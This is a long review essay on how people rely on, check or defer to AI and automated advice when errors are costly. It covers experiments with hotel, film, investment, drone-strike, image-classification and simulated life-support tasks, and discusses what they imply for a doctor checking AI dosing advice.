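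The researchers also did not record whether participants looked for the answer elsewhere. Participants worked online, and could have answered most of the questions by finding a still from the film. Asking the AI was free and its answer was easy to ignore, so it's a little surprising that people asked less often when money was at stake. Perhaps they trusted it less than their confidence ratings suggest, or perhaps they looked up answers in another browser tab. If they looked up answers, the apparent drop in reliance would partly reflect verification.

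Some of these results agree with experiments that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not eliminate the effect. The experiments did not measure whether people declined to answer.

### Investing real money on advice

Participants in the hotel and film studies said little about whether they trusted the AI. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, compared people's attitudes with what they did when they could win or lose real money on investments. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes three of their experiments with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI, and most preferred a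 human. They then made a provisional investment, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

The AI's advice influenced participants about as much as the human's did. In one of the experiments, participants who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) gives more detail on two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants, which are probably the first two of the three. Participants played 32 investment rounds in one and 26 in the other. Both experiments measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the gap between their initial choice and the advice. Someone who plans to invest £100, is advised to invest £200 and settles on £143 has a weight of advice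 of 0.43, which was the average per round in the smaller experiment.

Participants mildly preferred human advisers, averaging 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), where 50 meant indifference. Those with strong preferences followed their preferred kind of adviser more, but people's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their stated preference did.

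This is fairly good evidence that distrust of AI in general doesn't stop a particular piece of AI advice from influencing people, even with money at risk. One explanation is that people judge the recommendation separately from their opinion of the technology. The evidence about the cost of errors is much weaker, because everyone had money at stake and there was no comparison group with less to lose. The researchers also did not examine whether the AI's investment advice was any good, so a weight of 0.43 could be too high or too low.

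### How much of the disagreement comes from the measure

Put side by side, the hotel and film studies seem to contradict each other. Pressure made people change their answers more often after seeing AI advice in one and made them use it less in the other. Much of the contradiction disappears once the outcomes are separated:

| When errors cost more | Haduong and Smith | Marcoccia and colleagues |
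|---|---|---|
| Use of the advice | Changed more answers after seeing it | Asked for it less often |
| Checking | No clear change in time spent | Not recorded |
| Declining to answer | Not possible | More often with reminders, though not clearly so without AI when advice was automatic |
| Accuracy | No clear change | Higher for people with AI access |

Acceptance of the advice is the least informative of these outcomes. The hotel task was a forced choice in which both errors were equally bad, so raising the stakes didn't change which choice was better. People who take the stakes seriously could therefore accept the advice more often, less often or just as often when the stakes are higher. The weight of advice in an investment task is similarly hard to interpret. An investor with more to lose might follow the adviser more closely because the adviser seems better informed, or less closely because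 a mistake would hurt more. If some investors do one and some do the other, the average doesn't change.

Declining to answer is a more useful measure because it lets participants show caution. Memory researchers had found as early as 1996 that people withhold more answers as the penalty for errors rises, so the increase in the film experiments was to be expected. The increase was also small, which is harder to explain by the choice of measure.

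The quality of the advice explains some of the difference in accuracy. Extra scepticism raises participants' accuracy when the AI is almost always wrong, but not when the AI is right half the time and the participants are guessing. A fair test would need advice that is mostly right, with errors that people can find if they make an effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes that meet these conditions, and a larger bonus did reduce over-reliance.

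Differences in measurement don't explain everything, though. The film experiment that stated the rule once and the one that used reminders had the same questions, payments and outcome. Among people with AI access, stakes raised the rate of declining by 0.4 percentage points in the first and 6.2 in the second. That gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reminders may have made the difference, because a penalty that people have forgotten can't affect them. Or, as the researchers suspected, the confidence ratings in the first experiment may have nudged people into guessing. They changed both features at once, so it isn't clear which mattered. Among people without AI, the gap was about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

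In the film experiments, people asked for less advice when money was at stake, but confidence with AI access hardly changed (73.5, compared with 75.9 when no money was at stake). In the investment experiments, trust affected which adviser people wanted but not how far they followed the AI. The study of decision assistance that Ebinger and colleagues cite found a mismatch between trust and verification, but none of the experiments here that varied payment recorded both.

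### From cents to serious losses

Experiments in which participants lose ten cents for an error reveal less about decisions where an error could cause a fatal overdose than the word "stakes" suggests, partly because checking the AI's advice takes time.

Haduong and Smith guaranteed their workers $20 an hour, or about 33 cents a minute. When half of the advice is wrong, a perfect check saves half the cost of an error on average. That saving is 5 cents in the low-stakes half, equal to nine seconds of work. In the high-stakes half it is 40 cents, so a minute of checking would barely pay for itself, and only if the check almost never failed. A participant who only glanced at the advice could therefore have been making a good decision. The same reasoning would not justify a doctor who only glanced at advice about a blood thinner.

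For this reason, a weak response to a small penalty is poor evidence that people would respond weakly to a large one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether larger penalties, or a threat to people's reputation, would bring back more of the missing "I don't know" answers. A strong response to the first ten cents of a penalty also can't be scaled up to predict the response to a larger one, because the optimal checking rate can rise steeply over one range of losses and hardly at all over the next.

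Participants in these experiments mostly risked losing a bonus they didn't yet have. Haduong and Smith described this as a loss because that may feel worse than a smaller gain, but participants still left no poorer than they arrived. Outside the experiments, a serious error usually harms someone else as well. A doctor who gives the wrong dose on an AI's advice can't withdraw it. She risks her patient's life and perhaps her licence, and she may have to explain to a colleague why she accepted the advice. Each of these could change her behaviour in ways that a larger bonus wouldn't, including ways that protect her more than the patient.

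A doctor also has training that the participants lacked, and she can use a kidney result and a dosing table to check the AI's advice. People guessing about hotel reviews had no effective way to check it, however much they wanted to. But the doctor has other patients waiting, while the participants had nothing else to do.

The tendency to underestimate the chance of being wrong seems most likely to carry over to decisions with higher stakes. People with AI access in the film experiments were far too sure of answers that were mostly wrong, and attaching money to those answers barely lowered their confidence. A doctor who feels equally sure of a wrong dose might see no need to check it, even if she knows what an overdose would do. The higher stakes could make her check anyway, but experiments with a ten-cent penalty can't show whether they would.

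## Experiments in which errors are described as grave

Some researchers tell participants that an error would send an innocent person to prison or kill a child, instead of charging them a few cents for it. The researchers can make the harm as severe as they like, but it is imaginary, and participants' pay doesn't depend on how severe it is.

Researchers who vary "gravity" or "severity" in this way may be varying any of three things. The first is how serious the whole decision is. Prescribing for a patient with a blood clot, for example, is more serious than recommending a vitamin. The second is potential severity, which is how bad a possible error would be. Even for the patient with the clot, the dosing system could make a harmless mistake, such as proposing a capsule instead of a tablet, or a fatal one. The third is experienced severity, which is the severity of an error the person has already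 seen the system make.

How serious an error could be does not affect how often the system is wrong, but seeing an error should raise the doctor's estimate of the error rate. The estimate should rise by the same amount whether the error was harmless or fatal, though a fatal error also shows her how bad the system's errors can be.

### Choosing an adviser for a grave decision

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) varied the seriousness of the decision. They asked 143 German students to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide its service. Each student saw one of six services. For every service, the students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students then drew a card to determine whether the service succeeded, and earned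 €4 if it did. Seven of the ten cards in the pack were winners if they had chosen the algorithm, and six if they had chosen the experts.

The students also rated how serious their scenario was:

| Service | Average gravity (0 to 10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 54% |
| Driving | 8.88 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.87 | 61% |
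| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 76% |

Filiz and colleagues classed the top three services as serious and the bottom three as trivial. In the serious group, 51% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 71% in the trivial group. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to think harder about important decisions. With only about 70 students in each group, the true gap could be from about 4 to 36 percentage points.

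Researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion. Some use the term for a general dislike of algorithms, but Filiz and colleagues reserve it for people who know that the algorithm is more likely to succeed and still turn it down. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) point out in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* that it is no longer clear whether people are averse to algorithms by default. Even in this experiment, 61% of the students chose the algorithm.

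The experts fail in 40 of 100 cases and the algorithm in 30, so choosing the experts means ten extra failures, which do more harm when errors are grave. The students were most likely to choose the experts where that extra harm would be greatest, a pattern Filiz and colleagues call the "tragedy of algorithm aversion". The students themselves lost an expected €0.40 by choosing the experts, whichever service they saw.

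The students' choices may be defensible, because they knew how often each option failed but not how badly. If the algorithm's typical failure did over a third more harm than the experts', then 30 of its failures would do more harm than 40 of theirs. Someone could easily believe that about driverless cars. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers varied how serious the decision was but left the students to imagine how severe the errors might be.

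The services also differ in ways other than gravity. Algorithms already do much of the work in weather forecasting, while self-driving cars are less mature, so the students may not have found a 70% success rate equally believable for both. Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of splitting the six services into two groups of three. The split into serious and trivial gave the largest gap, but a split by how widely algorithms are already used came fairly close, with a gap of 16 points (*p* = 0.056). Six services are too few to tell these explanations apart. The researchers suggest a cleaner test that uses one service, such as reading MRI scans, and varies only how dangerous the suspected disease is.

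Filiz and colleagues cite two earlier studies whose findings on whether gravity matters seem to conflict. In the study by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, people's dislike of algorithms depended on the type of decision. In the study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, the consequences of an algorithm's error made no difference to people's reactions. These findings may be compatible, since the type of decision is different from the consequences of an error.

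### Answering a robot that disagrees

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people showed little resistance to an AI system's advice about whom to kill. They ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 American adults online. More resistance might be expected if people avoid algorithms in serious matters.

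Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard or read a robot's opinion, and then answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, they decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they were right. The robot disagreed with their first answer half the time, regardless of whether that answer was correct.

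To make the task feel grave, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire could also do harm.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switched after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
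| Final answer right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept the first answer after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

After the robot disagreed, participants' decisions on whether to fire also went against their first answer, in 61.9% of cases in the laboratory and 66.7% online. The robot disagreed only half of the time, and answers hardly changed when it agreed. Accuracy over all 12 decisions must therefore have fallen by roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online, about half as much as in the disagreements alone.

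If first answers were right as often in the disagreements as overall, the laboratory participants switched away from about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. In the terms of the judge-advisor studies, their relative AI reliance was about 0.72 and their relative self-reliance about 0.47, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. On the same assumption, the online participants switched away from 62% of their wrong answers and 70% of their right ones. This is odd, because the researchers found, using a statistical model, that online participants were also more likely to switch when they had been wrong. Perhaps the online participants' first answers were right more often in the disagreements than overall, or one of the figures is wrong.

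Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. Participants were wrong to trust the robot's ability, since it answered at random, but switching made some sense given what they believed. Laboratory participants who switched had rated their confidence in their first answer at only 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who didn't switch. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Anyone who believed the robot was better had good reason to follow it when unsure, however many lives were at stake, because when both possible errors are equally bad, the best choice is the answer more likely to be correct.

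Participants had little chance to correct that belief. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people could have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often. But if their errors were independent, a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time in about a third of cases. By chance, it would disagree in at least six of 12 cases about one time in six.

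Neither experiment had a comparison group making trivial decisions, so it is unclear whether the gravity of the task made people more or less willing to change their answers. Participants were less likely to abandon a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests that the gravity made them more careful. They apparently needed more persuading to kill than to hold fire, even though the researchers had told them that both errors would lead to civilian deaths.

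The robot's appearance made little difference to how often people switched. Laboratory participants switched about as often for a life-sized robot in the room as for a projected one. Online participants switched in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and in 65.1% with a machine that gave its opinions in a text box. People who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more, which suggests they followed it at least partly because they thought it was competent.

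### After a grave error

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, studied severity as people experience it. Their 364 online participants saw a simulated AI system classify 14 images, said whether they agreed with each classification, and then learned the right answer. Some imagined that they were military operators looking for security risks, and the rest that they were social media moderators protecting children aged 13 to 17.

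The system made one error or none. An error could be of high or low severity, according to ratings from a separate group of 117 people, and it came first, last or at a random point. Two settings, two levels of severity and four timings (including "never") made 16 conditions, with about 23 people in each. Every error was a false alarm, in which the system flagged something harmless. Participants rated their trust at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5:

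| | Error first | Error at a random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Low severity | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Nobody in the last column saw an error, so the 0.14 gap between the two groups there gives some idea of how much these averages vary by chance.

Trust was about the same after a minor error as with no error, whenever the error came. A severe error lowered trust, especially when it came last. Across all timings, trust averaged 3.03 in the high-severity conditions and 3.27 in the low-severity ones (*p* = 0.039). Timing had a clearer effect (*p* < 0.001), but mainly because that comparison includes the people who saw no error. Without them, the evidence is modest for both severity (*p* = 0.043) and timing (*p* = 0.047), and weaker that severity matters more when the error comes last (*p* = 0.08).

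A late error may reduce trust more because no correct classifications follow it to rebuild that trust. People who saw a severe error first then saw 13 correct classifications, and their trust ended up 0.42 below the no-error level, compared with 0.68 below for those who saw the error last. If the error initially reduced trust equally in both groups, those who saw it first had regained about two-fifths of the trust they lost. This fits Lee and See's description of how trust recovers after a fault.

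If a system's error rate is constant, its accuracy is the same whether an error came first or last. But if the system may be getting worse, perhaps after a software update, a recent error is better evidence of its current accuracy than an old one. A doctor could then be right to react more strongly to a wrong dose it recommended yesterday than to one it recommended last year.

Freel and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the military and social media settings, and the setting didn't significantly change the effects of an error's severity or timing. Their data therefore don't really support their conclusion that severe late errors are particularly damaging in high-stakes settings such as the military one. Compared with no error, a severe late error lowered trust by 0.85 in the military setting and 0.55 in the social media setting. Only the military drop was statistically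 significant, but the difference between the two drops is little more than its standard error. The social media drop would have been significant by itself, with a *p*-value of about 0.003, but the researchers applied a strict correction for comparing many pairs of conditions.

The questionnaire may also exaggerate the effect of severity on trust. Three of its 12 statements are about risk, caution and negative consequences, such as "I feel I must be cautious". A person who has just seen a severe error may agree more strongly with these even if they think the system is as competent as before. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if the trust score is the average of all 12 answers, the answers to these three would each have to shift by more than two points to produce the final gap in trust between severe and minor errors.

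One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." That is a reasonable response to discovering the consequences of a system's errors when its error rate is already known. The discovery would justify more checking, but Freel and colleagues measured its effect on reported trust, not on whether participants relied on the advice or checked it. When the error came on the last image, participants had no further advice to accept or check.

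### Why gravity can go with both rejection and overtrust

The students who chose human experts for grave decisions picked their adviser in advance, whereas the participants who gave way to a robot about killing were responding to an adviser that disagreed with them.

The same fear of a fatal error can put the doctor off the AI system when she is choosing an adviser and make her defer to it when she is unsure. Suppose the hospital asks her whether the system or a pharmacist should advise on blood thinners. With no particular patient in mind, she compares the two kinds of adviser. She may ask who would answer for a death, and rejecting the system does no visible harm, because nobody can point to the patients it would have saved. The hospital installs the system anyway. Later, she is unsure of a dose, and the system proposes a different one. The alternative is now her own doubtful answer, and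 if she overrules the system and the patient dies, she will have to explain why she overruled it.

The investment experiments, which did not vary how grave the errors were, showed a similar split between preference and influence. Most participants preferred a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them about as much as a human's did.

Trust may also depend on the kind of question, since a machine can be expected to remember a symbol well but not to resolve a moral dilemma well. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, compared robot and human advisers on military dilemmas. People advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". None of them mentioned following it blindly, but people seldom describe their own behaviour that way, so their comments are weak evidence of how much the robot influenced them.

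The difference between choosing an adviser and answering one that disagrees is only a plausible explanation, because the studies also differed in other ways. The students knew both success rates and could choose an expert, while the drone participants knew neither rate and could rely only on their own memory. Most of the drone participants also faced a robot that kept arguing. A direct test would have the same people choose an adviser and later answer one that disagrees, on the same task, with grave errors for half of them and trivial errors for the rest.

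### What an imagined loss can show

A story about a dying child can make participants feel guilt and responsibility that a ten-cent penalty can't. Their reluctance to abandon an answer of "civilian" suggests that they feel some of this even when they know the missile isn't real. Holbrook and colleagues also report that participants took the task seriously, though the online experiment excluded anyone who said otherwise.

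In these experiments, checking the AI's advice takes a participant as much time as it would take a doctor, but it protects only a fictional patient. As with the ten-cent penalties, participants are therefore likely to check less than they would if lives depended on it.

Choosing between an algorithm and an expert takes no effort, so it avoids that problem, but the students had little money at stake. Choosing the expert cost them an average of 40 cents. A hospital manager who made the same choice would be accepting ten more failures in every 100 cases. Filiz and colleagues presume that paying €8 instead of €4 for success would hardly change the results, but they didn't test this.

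The gravity of errors may also affect the trust people report more than it affects their behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reports this pattern in a review of six articles, most of which used described risks instead of real losses. In an experiment by Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler (2024), higher risk reduced stated trust in AI, relative to trust in human advice, more than it changed reliance. In one by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), trust ratings fell more than reliance did when the AI made errors. The other four articles did not measure how behaviour changed, so only these two experiments support the pattern.

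Even those two are hard to interpret, because trust and reliance are measured on different scales. If trust falls by half a point out of five and people accept 5% fewer recommendations, it isn't obvious which changed more. A researcher could compare each change with the normal variation between people, but that would only show which measure is more sensitive, not whether reliance fell far enough.

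## Why people still accept wrong advice when much is at stake

Suppose the dosing system proposes too much of a blood thinner, and the kidney results on the same screen show the dose is unsafe. The doctor might accept the dose because she doesn't register that this drug is dangerous. She might know the danger but never look at the kidney results, or look at them without taking them in. Or she might see that they contradict the system and decide the system is right anyway. A hospital needs to know which of these happened, because a danger label won't help a doctor who already knows the drug is dangerous.

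Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that the two overlap and that both depend on attention. On this account, a doctor who stops watching for drug interactions that the system misses is much like one who accepts its proposed doses unchecked, because both have moved their attention elsewhere.

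Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn against treating complacency as the natural explanation when people accept wrong advice. They argue that how a person uses computer help depends on the details of each case, the person's skills and the computer's design. So the same doctor could follow wrong advice for one patient and catch it for the next without becoming less complacent.

### When the stakes go unnoticed

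A dosing screen that looks the same for a vitamin and a blood thinner does not remind the doctor that an error with the blood thinner is more dangerous. In the film experiments, the penalty had more effect on people with AI access when every question came with a reminder, though the reminder may not have been the only reason.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes how students responded to written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. Each time, Skitka told the students how reliable both sources were and how risky a mistake would be.

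In one scenario, the computer reported a fire in an aircraft's first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The 70 students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. The distance to the nearest airport did not affect their choices, and it should not have, because shutting down the wrong engine was equally bad whichever one it was.

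The stakes did matter when one possible error was more serious than the other. Another 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. One source indicated that it was overheating and the other that it was fine. A shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of people. Students chose to shut down in just under 70% of cases, and they favoured it more strongly when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

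Skitka calls this a bias towards action, because students sometimes followed the less reliable source when it called for a shutdown. But shutting down can be the right choice in that situation. For example, a computer that is right 80% of the time might report overheating while gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong. If the two err independently and the odds of overheating were even beforehand, the chance that the reactor is overheating is now 31%. Shutting it down is then better if a missed overheating would be more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown. If overheating is rare, the ratio has to be much higher, but a release of radioactivity might still be bad enough to justify a shutdown.

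These results suggest showing the doctor the effects of an overdose next to the proposed dose. But the students had nothing else to attend to, and a doctor who sees a danger label on every second drug may stop reading them.

### When people don't look

Skitka also had 80 students perform simulated flight tasks, such as watching gauges and reporting their position. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the session's 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

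| Average number of correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 12 events the aid got wrong | 11.83 | 5.64 |
| All 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong.

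The aid still helped the students overall, because it gained them about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6. This count treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on the 12 events the aid got wrong did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on the others, the students would have done better without the aid.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect doesn't explain why they followed it. Those who believed that it made them more accurate, or that it took responsibility off them, followed more wrong instructions, with correlations of .59 and .66. But they answered the questions about these beliefs at the end, so students who had already made many errors could have adopted the beliefs afterwards.

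People can also learn from experience to stop checking advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) expected trust and reliance to reinforce each other, so that people check less and less while nothing goes wrong. If a dosing system is wrong 2% of the time, 98 of every 100 checks a doctor skips do no harm and save her some time. This is true whether the drug is a blood thinner or a vitamin, so she can't learn the stakes from skipping checks until a patient is harmed.

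The researchers have only weak evidence of their own that a run of correct advice makes people careless. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it, and students could check the diagnosis by clicking to open the relevant readings. In the second of two experiments, the aid gave 88 students either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one. Six of the 44 who had seen 5 correct diagnoses followed the wrong one, as did five of the 44 who had seen 20. Students who had never seen the aid fail trusted it more as the long run of correct diagnoses went on, but they didn't open significantly fewer of the readings they needed to check it. The longest session lasted only about two hours, though, much less than a year on a hospital ward.

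The difficulty of a check had a clearer effect on how thoroughly students checked. In the first experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two readings were enough to check a diagnosis. For the most complex faults, where a check also meant intervening in the system, they completed 91.1% of the steps. Students skipped the most steps on these faults if their aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis.

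Other tasks draw attention away from checking, and time pressure probably reduces checking further. Ryan Kennedy, who studies trust in automation at the University of Houston, says in Axios' *In AI we trust — too much* (2019) that people tend to trust an algorithm when they have to decide quickly with little information. A busy doctor has good reason to check less, but should cut checks on blood thinners less than checks on vitamins, because errors with blood thinners can do more harm.

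A hospital could make checks easier, for example by putting the kidney result next to the dose. It could also make the system wait before it acts. In a 2002 experiment, Lorenz and co-authors gave some participants an aid that carried out its plan after a fixed interval unless they vetoed it. These participants spent more time checking than people who had to carry out the actions themselves. In the 2012 experiment, people who could confirm the aid's plan immediately spent less time checking than those with the least automated aid. The interval may explain why the results differ, but Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make the 2002 result hard to interpret.

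### Making people answer for their decisions

Several experiments tested whether people check automation more when they expect to have to justify their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused this, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

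What people are accountable for also matters. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Making them accountable for how fast they responded, or for how well they tracked a moving target, did not reduce these errors. A hospital that judges its doctors on the number of patients they see may therefore get faster prescribing without more checking.

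*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that accountability helped most when the aid was poor. In a simulation, 52 students tried to identify combatants with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors unless they were held accountable. Each condition had about 13 people, so the result is only suggestive.

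People who are held accountable for a decision may also do what they think the person judging them wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, point out that anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to worse decisions. If her manager thinks the dosing system is excellent, the doctor may find it easier to defend a wrong dose the system proposed than a right one she chose against its advice. She might do better if she had to explain what evidence she checked, since that requirement doesn't favour either accepting or rejecting the advice.

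### Training people to expect failures

Telling people to check an aid's advice seems to help surprisingly little. Skitka had 144 students do the flight tasks, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs, with an aid that again gave six wrong instructions. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they had to. A third group also had to verify them, and Skitka explained to this group the errors that people make with automation and how to avoid them.

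Crews in the first group followed an average of 3.84 wrong instructions, those in the second 3.31, and those in the third 2.59. Skitka reports that the explanation worked better than either of the other kinds of training. Going by the averages and spread in her report, the third group's average is about 2.7 standard errors below the first group's, but only about 1.6 below the second group's, a difference that could be due to chance. A "Verify" prompt with every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did a second crew member. None of these measures reduced the number of events that crews missed because the aid had not announced them.

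The European Union's AI Act relies partly on this kind of awareness. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Skitka's results suggest that awareness alone will leave many errors in place, since even the students who had heard about automation bias followed over 40% of the wrong instructions.

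Letting people see the system fail looks more promising. In the second life-support experiment, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it failed at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The numbers are small, and an exact test gives a *p*-value of just under 0.05. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had similarly found in 2008 that people who had not seen the aid fail during training were more likely to accept its diagnoses without fully checking them.

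The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Manzey and colleagues compared the students in the longer sessions. After an early failure, trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but these students kept opening 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had no early failure. A hospital that used a trust questionnaire to decide when to repeat the training would therefore probably repeat it too early.

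To copy this training, the hospital could plant a wrong dose of blood thinner in a practice session and then show the doctor which test result would have revealed the error. It would also have to tell her how rare such errors really are. If 1 practice dose in 10 is wrong, she may conclude that the system is wrong 10% of the time instead of 2%. She might then use the quick check from the earlier calculations, which does more harm than good at an error rate of 2%.

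### Looking without taking it in

People can also open the evidence that advice is wrong and still follow it. In the first life-support experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid got it right.

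Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about the same time as before. The students who missed it seem to have kept up their checking routine without paying attention to what they saw. The times alone can't prove this, because students who noticed a contradiction would have stopped to think about it.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues therefore paused the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. This let them sort the 11 students who accepted it:

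| What happened | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked.

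Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking directly at. A student might also have seen the low reading briefly, then misremembered it as the value that fitted the diagnosis they had accepted. The questions came immediately, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Either way, a record that the doctor opened the kidney results doesn't prove that she used them.

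More reminders to check won't help someone who already checks without paying attention. She might read the evidence more attentively if she needed it to reach her own answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in 2021, in an experiment with 199 people who made decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI. One version of the interface required an answer before it showed the advice, another made people wait for the advice, and a third showed it only on request. As a group, these interfaces reduced over-reliance more than showing the advice with an explanation did.

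People gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least help. The experiment did not measure whether people took in more of the evidence, and its bad food choices harmed nobody. A hospital could limit the annoyance by asking doctors to choose a dose before seeing the AI's advice only when the drug is dangerous. Doctors would then put in extra effort when the stakes are high, which they may not reliably do on their own.

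### Seeing the conflict and deferring

Axios describes a 2016 medication error in which a pharmacist chose the wrong drug from a computer list of similar names. A nurse noticed the discrepancy but gave the drug anyway, assuming that the electronic record was correct. The patient suffered heart and blood pressure problems.

In this case, the computer had stored a person's mistake and made no recommendation of its own, but the nurse treated the record as independent evidence that the drug was right. A call to the pharmacist would probably have settled the question.

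In the life-support experiment, only one student saw that the readings contradicted the aid and still followed it. But the contradiction was clear, and the students had trained for hours. People have more reason to defer to an aid when their own evidence is doubtful, as in the drone experiments, where participants had only a brief memory of a photograph.

To decide when to defer to the system, the doctor needs a good idea of how likely it is to be right about this patient. When Skitka told students how reliable both sources were, they had no general tendency to side with the computer. Similarly, Matthew Lungren, a Stanford researcher, told Axios in 2019 that physicians sometimes followed an AI model that was clearly wrong, but made fewer mistakes when its recommendation came with an estimate of its accuracy. An average accuracy figure could still mislead the doctor if the system handles patients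 like this one badly.

Another option is to have the system describe the problem without saying what to do. In a study by Sarter and Schroeder that Manzey and colleagues discuss, pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. Wrong information from an aid worsened the pilots' decisions more when the aid recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was. In the life-support experiment, however, the amount of help made no clear difference. Wrong diagnoses misled 6 of 14 students whose aid only named the fault, 7 of 14 whose aid also listed the repairs, and 5 of 14 whose aid carried them out.

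### Trials with doctors

Wrong advice also misleads doctors, who have far more training for their decisions than students have for a simulated space capsule. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that 27 radiologists became much less accurate at classifying mammograms when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified about 82% and 45% correctly.

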